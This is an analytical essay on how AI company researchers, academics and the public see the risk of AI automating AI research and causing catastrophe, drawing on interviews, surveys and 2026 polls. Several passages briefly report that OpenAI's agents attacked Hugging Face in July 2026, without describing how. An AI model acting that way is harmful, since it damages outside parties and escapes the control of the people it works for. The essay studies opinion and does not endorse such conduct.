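Most of the company researchers expected AI to progress steadily from good coding assistants to systems that run whole research projects. The academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One doctoral student argued that it is hard for a language model to come up with ideas that transform a field, because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher thought people exaggerate how suddenly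 things will change. Former company researchers had mixed views.

These comparisons are fragile. The team invited 182 people and did not choose them at random. It found seven of its participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal networks and recommendations. All three methods favour people who already find the subject interesting, although the team also tried to include contrarians. Field alone sorted the interviews by theme, so no second reader checked his decisions. The team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify participants' positions for the group comparisons. If Claude misclassified one of the seven current company researchers, that group's result would shift by 14 percentage points. The interviews are a good source for the reasons people give, but they don't reliably show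 how many people hold each view.

Participants generally reported that their colleagues shared their views. Field, Douglas and Krueger take this as a sign that the answers reflect the views of whole institutions, but it may only reflect the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many others agree with us.

### Limits and reporting rules

The interviewers also asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Participants were divided on these, and even supporters saw problems. A red line precise enough to measure, such as a test score, may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to apply. One company researcher said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to prove that they were following the rules. Others worried that a limit that comes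 too early would block useful work and one that comes too late would be useless.

So researchers who consider automated AI research a severe risk don't necessarily want a fixed limit on it. An agreement between developers to stop at a certain point would have the same problems, however worried its signatories were.

Transparency was more popular than red lines. Field, Douglas and Krueger write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency. In the paper, they count only five who clearly preferred transparency to red lines, often without being asked about it directly. Both can be true, because someone can support reporting rules without preferring them to red lines, but they published no count to support "almost all". The most common proposals were mandatory reports on progress in automating AI research, more visibility into the models that companies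 use internally, and meaningful human oversight.

Many participants expected companies to become more secretive. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason they gave for secrecy was that a release could help competitors catch up. If they are right, each company will know less about its rivals' progress when an agreement to slow down would depend on that knowledge.

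*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports an earlier survey on what AI companies should do. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues sent 50 statements about safety and governance practices to 92 leading experts at AI companies, universities and civil society organisations, and 51 replied. Response options ranged from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with an "I don't know" option. *New Survey*, a summary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives the main finding as a broad consensus in favour of many of the practices.

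This survey is now mainly of historical interest, and it never measured how worried company staff were. The researchers picked whom to invite, and staff were only one of three groups. Agreeing that companies "should" do something also reveals little about how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% may well support a cheap safety test, while someone who puts it at 20% may refuse to delay a release for the test unless competitors do the same.

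### Who can talk about it

Every participant at a frontier company told Field, Douglas and Krueger that staff regularly discuss AI improving itself, and that their companies encourage these discussions. One said that leaders themselves bring up concerns. Another said that even colleagues who don't believe in human-level AI take part.

Academics described a different atmosphere. A doctoral student said that raising such scenarios risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor said scepticism is part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A company researcher made the most serious charge, that academics can't discuss the subject because they would lose funding. That researcher was describing other people's workplaces, and nobody in the study checked the claim.

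These habits could mislead each side. A professor who privately thinks an intelligence explosion is quite possible might keep quiet at seminars to protect her reputation. A friend at an AI company might then notice that academics never mention the subject and conclude that they haven't thought about it. (One company researcher in the study complained that academics seem "less clued in" than many politicians.) The professor might hear from AI companies mainly when they launch a product or raise money, and never hear their employees' worried conversations over lunch, so she might take the companies' talk of transformative AI for salesmanship.

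The interviews do not show that this has happened on a large scale. The team did not ask company staff to estimate what academics believe, or the reverse, so there are no estimates to compare with actual beliefs. Silence can't explain the whole difference between the groups, because the academics were more sceptical even in anonymous interviews, where they had little reason to hide a belief in fast progress.

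Participants offered other explanations. One is that the academics most convinced that AI will become very powerful often leave for the companies. Another is that frontier companies depend on investors, who may reward bold promises, while academics depend on reviewers, who punish them. A third came from a former company researcher, who said that people inside have repeatedly watched arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false.

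Researchers could test these explanations by following people who change jobs. If selection is the main cause, new hires should already have been more convinced than the colleagues they left behind. If experience matters most, their views should shift after they arrive. If commercial interests lead staff to exaggerate, their claims should be bolder in public than in anonymous interviews, and perhaps more moderate after they leave and sell their shares. The study included four former employees, but their views on the path to automation were mixed and nobody recorded what they thought before, so it can't settle the question.

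The companies may also be less open than the participants suggested. AIWI has summarised 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which people had concerns about safety risks and leadership at frontier companies. In September 2026 a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google told The New York Times how staff were discussing AI's risks. They used office messaging channels, but also encrypted chats and private dinners, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Some may have used the private settings to talk to people at other companies rather than to hide from their managers. Still, a company can encourage debate about whether AI might escape human control and be much less keen on debate about whether to stop building it.

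Speaking in public is even harder. In an online discussion in 2025, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind wrote that large companies let staff talk to journalists only if they trust the staff not to cause embarrassing headlines. He advised people to assume that nobody representing a large company in the media is fully speaking their mind. People at rival companies who read those interviews may mistake careful phrasing for a lack of concern.

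### When leaders sound more worried than their staff

Some chief executives have publicly given alarming estimates of the risk. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. It is much less clear whether their employees agree.

In another online discussion, one participant was baffled that most people at the leading companies apparently don't take their leaders' warnings of extinction seriously. An OpenAI employee replied that this was normal, because for most people a job is just a job, and the average Amazon worker probably has no strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. This exchange is anecdotal, since nobody in the discussion had counted how many employees take the warnings seriously, and one employee of a large company knows only part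 of it.

If the impression is right, growth could be part of the reason. The same employee said that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year. In a company that doubles every year, at least half the staff have been there for less than a year and at least three-quarters for less than two. Most of these newer employees joined when OpenAI was already a large and famous employer rather than a small group with unusual ideas about the future, and those who came from Google or Amazon brought those companies' habits with them.

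The employee says that many people who fear an existential catastrophe refuse to work at OpenAI, and that many who care a great deal about this risk become stressed and leave. This is consistent with the claim that people who believe AI will be very powerful move from universities to companies, because they don't necessarily believe it will be dangerous.

Other employees may share the fear without showing it. Someone can believe that AI may kill everyone and still work hard to keep her company ahead if she thinks it would use its power more responsibly than a rival. One participant in the discussion found it worrying that people at so many AI companies think their own employer would be more responsible than its rivals, even though they can't all be right.

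Another possible explanation, less flattering to leaders, is that they don't mean what they say. Ghaffary notes that critics have often dismissed the warnings as marketing. If they are marketing, staff who recognized this would be unconvinced. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* quotes Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that more senior employees are generally more concerned. That would produce a gap between leaders and staff even if everyone were sincere, but it is one researcher's impression, posted just after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, had resigned in protest.

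Press reports from that month make employees at AI companies seem very worried. Nine of the employees who spoke to The New York Times said that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met to discuss what to do after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and that many agreed companies were building AI too quickly. An earlier article, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), described a government-commissioned report that claimed significant worry among workers at leading AI companies. But journalists hear mostly from people who want to talk, and worried employees have more reason to do so.

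Both pictures could be accurate. Suppose 60% of a company's 1,000 researchers are worried about a catastrophe, as are 10% of its 3,000 other employees. A reporter who talks to the researchers would find most of them worried. A survey of the whole company would find that 900 of 4,000 people are worried, or fewer than a quarter.

A person's role may matter as much as their employer. In Field's earlier survey, safety researchers differed from the other respondents, and they are also the staff outsiders hear from most. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 people and has published 12, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance of human extinction at about half. Another, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, says it is at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers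 warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. SMARTmania points out that Palisade concedes it found interviewees through its own contacts and ended up with too many from safety teams.

People who work on making AI more capable also disagree with each other. In the 2025 discussion, an OpenAI employee said dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity but very unlikely to kill or disempower people in the next few decades. The employee was glad to speed up AI development and opposed a pause. An Anthropic employee who does similar work called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and thought a decades-long global moratorium would be an improvement.

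The Anthropic employee also said they would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other companies felt the same way, but they stayed because they did not think any meaningful group elsewhere was reasoning like this. They had no trouble saying such things at Anthropic and assumed it would be harder at other companies. Their decision to stay therefore depended partly on a guess about what employees at other companies believe, and no survey exists that could test that guess.

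Guesses of this kind can easily be wrong. The Google DeepMind safety researcher wrote that he would be shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, could be persuaded to call publicly for everyone to shut down. By late July 2026, 1,134 people had signed a letter about pacing AI development, including 533 at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, according to the list copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The letter asked for far less than a shutdown, so it doesn't prove him wrong, but it does show that a milder request had much more support than his figure might have led people to expect.

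### Chinese developers

All the frontier companies in the study by Field, Douglas and Krueger have American owners, so its evidence about Chinese companies is second-hand. Participants who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A professor at a Chinese university had raised the subject on Weibo, a social network, and found that people thought it impossible or years away. The professor also said that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money".

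Field, Douglas and Krueger call this evidence speculative, and it has other weaknesses. People who comment on Weibo are not necessarily AI developers, and a developer who doubts an intelligence explosion may still worry that someone will use AI to make a biological weapon. There is also contrary evidence from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than others did. But "Asia" covers far more than China, and many of those respondents may work elsewhere.

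Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, signed a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The statement warned that AI systems "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) reports that he has also spoken about the need for research on aligning superintelligent systems. So the head of at least one Chinese developer has publicly accepted that the danger is possible, although this doesn't imply that he thinks it likely, and his signature doesn't show what his staff believe. He was the only person from industry among the Chinese signatories. Other executives may have disagreed, preferred not to take a public position, or not been asked.

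The statement goes further than a general warning and sets red lines, one of which is that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Field, Douglas and Krueger asked some of their participants about the same rule. Their participants as a whole were split over whether red lines are a good idea.

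## What the public believes

In polls from the autumn of 2026, most Americans said they were worried about AI and wanted its development to slow down. The share who feared for human survival depended on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, in a poll that the research firm Public First ran for Politico. But The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post in which only a third saw a "high risk" of human extinction.

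Three more polls dealt largely with the speed of development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers the broadcaster's poll with YouGov.

| Poll | Dates (2026) | US adults | What the question was about | Result |
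|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | "Almost certain" 17%, "significant" 20%, moderate 26% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | How fast AI development should go | Most want it slowed, not stopped |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 17–20 September | 1,277 | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | Good 55%, bad 13% |
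| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | National sample | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35% |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | Published 8 October | National sample | Speed of AI development | "Too fast" 64%, "about right" 27%, "too slow" 8% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October | National sample | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | High risk 33% |

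All six polls took place after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, so public concern may have been unusually high at the time.

### Why nobody should average these figures

Five of the polls give a headline figure, and these are 73%, 63%, 33%, 55% and 64%. Their average, 58%, is not the share of Americans who hold any one belief, because Quinnipiac measured concern, the Politico and ABC polls measured how likely people think a disaster is, and the other two measured opinions about the speed of development.

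Two people who both put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can give opposite answers when asked whether they are concerned, because one thinks about how bad extinction would be and the other about how unlikely it is. Questions about likelihood have a different weakness, because people mean different things by words such as "moderate" and "high". A moderate risk may be 5% to one person and 40% to another. The results of the Politico and ABC polls probably differ less than their headlines suggest, since 37% of people in the Politico poll chose "significant" or "almost certain", close to the 33% who chose "high risk" in the ABC poll.

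Many people also rate a disaster as likely when a survey asks about it. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of god and 25% of an alien invasion. The alien invasion figure suggests that respondents use "somewhat likely" loosely.

Whether people think AI is developing too fast depends on much more than whether they fear extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, but said he didn't know where AI would end up. Someone with his worries could say that AI is developing too fast without having a view on the chance of catastrophe.

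Results also depend on which answers a poll offers. Public First offered two, and 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four. Only 30% said that companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% chose slowing down. Presumably, many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is continuing would prefer something milder.

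Journalists sometimes confuse the share of people who see a risk from AI with the share who want a pause. Public First asked the same questions in five other countries, and 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports that 50.8% of people in Britain see a risk from uncontrolled AI development. That figure is the share who wanted a pause, as IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) shows. Close to two-thirds of people in Britain saw at least a moderate risk to humanity.

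### Slowing down and staying ahead

According to CBS News, Americans wanted to slow AI development and also wanted their country to develop AI faster than China. These wishes are compatible, because the United States would keep its lead if both countries slowed down by the same amount.

In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and slightly fewer than half said it was highly important for the government to compete with China, so some must have given both answers. If the second share was 45%, at least 9% of adults did, and the true figure is probably larger.

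In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important for the US to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. This shows which goal people rank first, but the pollsters did not ask them to consider possible downsides of putting safety first, such as a Chinese company releasing a more powerful system while American companies waited.

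One of the Politico questions came closer to that situation. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that majorities in several countries found it acceptable for their own country to fall behind others in AI if this meant a safer and more responsible approach. Trump voters in the US were less willing. Nearly half said the US should not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks, although more of them supported a pause (44%) than continued development (40%).

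This difference matters for coordination because a politician who reads that 55% of Americans think slowing down would be good might conclude that they would support her if the US slowed down alone. Some would, but others may have assumed that everyone would slow down together, and would turn against her if China did not.

### Trends on repeated questions

Comparing two different polls from separate years shows little about how opinion has changed, for the same reasons that the September polls can't be averaged. To measure change, pollsters have to ask the same question more than once. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-term data on opinions about AI is rare.

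The best series of surveys on extinction starts in April 2023, when YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%. That November, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question, and 43% were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for the same wording in a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. Concern appears to have fallen for a year and a half after the first wave of publicity about ChatGPT, although the third survey may have reached a different mix of people.

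Concern then rose again, at least among some Americans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If about a quarter of adults are liberals, a rise of 19 points among them would add about five points to the national figure. The change in the national figure also depends on moderates.

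In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. This result doesn't belong in the series because a person who worries about nuclear weapons and thinks AI is harmless should say yes to that question and no to the one about AI.

Research!America (2026), an alliance that campaigns for medical research, asked Americans in 2020, 2024 and 2026 to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about its risks to their quality of life. The share who chose the risks grew over the six years. Research!America connects this with the public learning more about AI. That may be right, but people's other experiences with technology companies over the same period could also explain it, and three surveys can't separate the two.

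Over shorter periods the changes are small. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI has a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, the highest since the pollster began asking in March. The margin of error was three points, so there may have been no change. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, close to the March result. Opinion moved little even though those months included the attack on Hugging Face and prominent warnings from inside the industry. Either most people had already made up their minds about AI, or such events change what people think about extinction but not about AI in their own lives.

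### Agreeing with a warning and worrying about it

In 2023 surveys of Americans by Rethink Priorities, 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Another 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot.

This is not dishonest. Someone can agree that their government should prepare for a large earthquake, because one might happen, and then not think about earthquakes for the rest of the year. Agreeing is also easy, because they aren't asked about taxes or what the government would have to neglect instead.

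Answers also depended on the time frame. 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for fifty years. When Rethink Priorities asked which threat was most likely to cause human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. People who worry about one extinction threat may worry little about others.

Pollsters have since come closer to measuring everyday worry by asking people to rank AI against other issues. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. About a quarter thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. At least three-quarters of those who considered extinction likely therefore left AI out of their top two. That would be strange if they meant "likely" in the usual sense, which is one more reason not to take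 such answers literally.

A different question in the same month gave a much higher figure. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The two results don't really conflict, because people asked about the next five years are more likely to choose a technology they expect to grow in importance, while voters picking two issues before an election will probably think about prices first. Some people who chose "AI development" may also have been thinking of job losses.

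*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) helps explain why so much agreement has produced so little pressure on politicians. It argues that prominent warnings about existential risk have not clearly increased public interest in AI regulation, and that talking to people directly about extinction may never work well, partly because people avoid reminders of their own death. This fits the 6% in The Argument's poll. But the paper predates September 2026, when 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. People can follow the news without voting on the issue, so that month's events don't refute the paper, but they do make it seem less likely that direct warnings will never work well.

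Staff at The Argument made a similar point about how quickly priorities can change. They compared AI with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. One of them feared that AI would become a leading issue for voters only after a crisis.

### Who worries more

In the United States, Democrats are now clearly more worried about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. In a YouGov poll for The Economist, run from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising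 quickly*, 2026).

The gap is narrower in the Politico poll, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) adds that 17% of each group considered this outcome almost certain. The groups differed on the next answer down, "significant risk", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

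In The Blaze's figures, 22% of all respondents had no opinion on whether to pause AI development, compared with 13% of Harris voters and 16% of Trump voters. People who voted for someone else or didn't vote must have been much more likely than either group to have no opinion.

The partisan gap in concern about AI ending humanity is recent. In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned. Nearly all of the gap opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives' concern hardly fell. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". His supporters may be following him, and some liberals may have become more worried because he dismissed the risk.

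Young Americans tend to be more negative about AI than older ones. AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than those over 60. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Neither result is about extinction, and young people may be more concerned about jobs because they have more of their working lives ahead of them.

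Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies psychology and decision-making, asked Americans about sixteen possible problems with AI, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems. It found that women and spiritual people tended to be slightly more concerned than others. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern.

The traits in Clearer Thinking's model, including age, sex and politics, together explained only 8% of the variance in people's levels of concern. Someone who used the model to guess how concerned strangers are would typically be off by only about 4% less than someone who guessed the average for everyone. This is consistent with polls showing a partisan gap, because two groups can differ by ten points and still both include many worried and many unworried people.

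In two surveys, people more familiar with AI were more likely to worry about it, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused the fear. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users of AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In the survey from late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents.

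A more recent survey found the opposite pattern. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* describes Chapman University's annual study of American fears, which surveyed 1,221 adults in April 2026. Among people who used AI at least once a week, 46% were afraid or very afraid that it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of those who never used it. This may only mean that the people who fear for politics are not the same people who fear extinction. Users may also have changed. In 2023, frequent users were likely to follow technology news and to have heard the arguments about extinction, whereas by 2026 many used AI because their employer expected them to.

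Differences in use can't easily explain why women worry more, at least on the earlier evidence. YouGov found in June 2025 that men were more likely than women to have used AI for many purposes, such as coding and entertainment. If frequent use goes with more concern, men should worry more than women.

### Outside the United States

Public First surveyed 12,407 people in the US, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. In every country, more than half saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and more people wanted a pause than wanted development to continue. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 50.8% in Britain. Only Britain and Canada (50.2%) were above half, both by less than the margin of error, which is more than two points. Digi24 therefore overstates the result when it reports a majority for a pause across the US, Canada and Europe.

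In the US, 17% of people said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The average across the six countries was 12%, which implies an average of about 11% in the other five. Caution about AI largely crosses party lines in Europe and Canada, according to *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026).

All six are rich Western countries, and the rest of the world seems more cheerful about AI. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of 37 countries that Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. But people can feel positive about AI and still fear a catastrophe. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 59% of people across many countries said in 2025 that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. The share who said these products made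 them nervous rose to 52% in the same period, so at least 11% must have said both.

The *AI Index* lists China among the countries most optimistic about AI. This is the best available evidence about the Chinese public, but it concerns products such as chatbots and translation tools. People who find these useful may or may not think that a much more powerful system could escape human control, and the Politico poll, which asked about destruction, did not cover China. The evidence therefore does not show whether the Chinese public is unworried about catastrophic risk or secretly shares Western fears.

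Russia has a more direct measure. In November 2026 the magazine Naked Science and the pollster Russian Field asked 1,800 adults whether fears that AI could get out of human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that more than 60% called them justified, but its breakdown of 18% "definitely" and 41% "rather" adds up to 59%. Another 31% called the fears exaggerated. Unlike in the US, older people were more worried, with 68% of those over 60 calling the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. Youth alone therefore doesn't make people more worried about AI, and the American pattern probably has a cause particular to the US, such as its job market or politics.

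### The public and the experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports 2024 surveys that put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts found through AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, while 17% of the public did. About half of the public was more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of the experts.

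*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) reports a survey in which registered voters and AI experts rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, ranging from bias and misinformation to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than experts did, and wanted slower AI development.

The public and the experts are closer on extinction, however, than these results suggest. Americans surveyed by Rethink Priorities gave it a median probability of around 15%, compared with 5% among researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and 10% in its 2024 one. The surveys worded their questions differently and asked about different periods, and most of the public have probably never worked out such a number. But the gap between 15% and 10% is small compared with the one between 17% and 56%. The two groups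 seem to disagree much more about how much good AI will do than about whether it could end in disaster.

One explanation for the gap is that the public is wrong. Most people know little about how AI systems work, and films have given them vivid pictures of robots killing everyone. If this were the main cause, better-informed people should be less worried, but in the American surveys of 2023 and 2024 the people who used AI often, or said they knew a lot about it, were more concerned about extinction than others. (Saying that one knows a lot about AI is weak evidence of knowing a lot.)

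Perhaps the experts are biased instead. Their salaries depend on AI, many chose the field because they expected it to do good, and they are less likely than a truck driver to lose their jobs to it soon. Knowing how to train a neural network also doesn't make them authorities on employment or elections. This explanation has a weakness too, since the same experts give a probability of extinction that a biased enthusiast would be unlikely to admit.

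A third possibility is that the two groups interpret the same question differently. Asked about AI's effect on the country, a researcher might think of new medicines, while a driver might think of driverless vehicles on the motorway, and both could be right. In the ABC poll, people distinguished between AI's effects on society and on themselves, with 57% calling it bad for society and 50% saying it was good for them personally.

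Trust probably accounts for part of the gap as well. Whether AI does harm depends on what companies and governments do to prevent it, and 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. An expert who knows the people working on safeguards may expect them to succeed, while someone who distrusts the industry expects them to give in to commercial pressure, so the two could estimate the risk differently even if they agreed about the technology.

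Surveys could do more to separate these explanations. A pollster could ask the public and experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe if companies take every reasonable precaution, and then how likely companies are to take them. If the two groups gave similar answers to the first question but different answers to the second, teaching the public about AI would do little to close the gap. Pollsters could also ask both groups for forecasts that can be checked within a year or two, such as unemployment among young programmers, and see whose were closer.

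## What people think other people believe

To find out whether people misjudge each other's views, pollsters can ask each member of a group whether they hold a view and what share of the group they think holds it. They then compare the average guess with the actual share. If 60% of a company's engineers say they are worried about AI and their average guess is 40%, they underestimate their colleagues' worry by 20 percentage points.

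The gap between the average guess and the true figure can be zero even when every guess is wrong. If 60% of engineers hold a view, but half of all engineers guess 40% and the other half guess 80%, the average guess is exactly right and every engineer is wrong by 20 points. Guesses also drift towards the middle, because someone with no idea what her colleagues think may answer "about half". This makes people seem to underestimate popular views and overestimate rare ones, even when they have no real impression of what others believe.

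### Researchers guessing about each other

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field behind chatbots and machine translation, on 32 disputed statements. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, with no neutral option. They then guessed what share of active researchers in the field would agree, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all who had done so.

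| Statement | Average guess | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Existing techniques, scaled up, can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| NLP researchers should make more use of insights from related sciences | 53% | 82% |
| Future NLP research will have a positive impact on the world | 71% | 87% |
| AI could plausibly bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century | 57% | 73% |
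| Understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority for the field | 56% | 58% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |

The error about scaling was the largest in the survey. Much of the attention in 2022 went to ever larger models, so a sceptic who followed the news could easily conclude that most of her colleagues believed in scaling. The statement was also extreme, and some respondents may have guessed how many colleagues were enthusiastic about scaling in general instead of how many agreed with it. Mistakes like this can change what people work on. Michael and colleagues point out that a young researcher may avoid a topic she considers important because she thinks reviewers won't value it.

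On AGI, which the survey left respondents to define for themselves, the average guess was only two points off. People who knew nothing and answered "half" would have been off by only eight, so this accuracy is weak evidence that respondents knew their colleagues' views. Still, Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers knew the subject was controversial, and remark that thanks to the survey they can now know that they know it, which is a step towards common knowledge among those who read the paper.

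The result on catastrophe is more striking, because drift towards the middle should have pushed the average guess well above the actual 36%, but it was 37%. This appears to be the only published comparison of guesses and answers about catastrophic risk among people who work on AI, and it shows no sign that NLP researchers in 2022 shared a worry that each of them thought was rare. The drift could still have hidden a small underestimate, if respondents with a definite impression guessed too low and those without one answered "half".

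Individual researchers guessed much less accurately than the average suggests. For example, 41% agreed that governments should regulate NLP, and the average guess was close, but 31% of respondents guessed that fewer than a fifth would agree. Across the statements, even the group with the most accurate guesses missed by 18.5 points on average. Some of that error comes from the answer format, since a guess of 20–40% counted as 30%. But many researchers must have badly misjudged opinion in their field, and a person deciding whether to raise the subject of catastrophe at work has to rely on her own estimate.

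Respondents who were more confident in their guesses were not reliably more accurate. Those who were "completely confident" had the largest average error, 20.9 points, and those who were "slightly confident" had the smallest. But the difference was only 2.4 points, and the completely confident group was 5% of the sample, or about sixteen people, which is too little evidence to conclude that confidence makes people less accurate.

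The sample is also a problem. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Respondents guessed what all active researchers believed, but their guesses could be compared only with the views of those who answered. If worried researchers were more willing to answer, the true share among all active researchers was below 36% and the average guess was too high.

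Respondents also complained about the wording on catastrophe. Some said they would have agreed with something milder than "all-out nuclear war", and others objected that an AI system's decisions can always be traced back to people. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post about the results, notes that respondents interpreted the question very differently. Some had in mind systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions and cause a weapons launch. Researchers could therefore guess correctly how many colleagues would agree without knowing what those colleagues feared.

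The survey was done before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and nobody appears to have repeated it. Many people have changed their minds about AI since then, perhaps without noticing that others have too.

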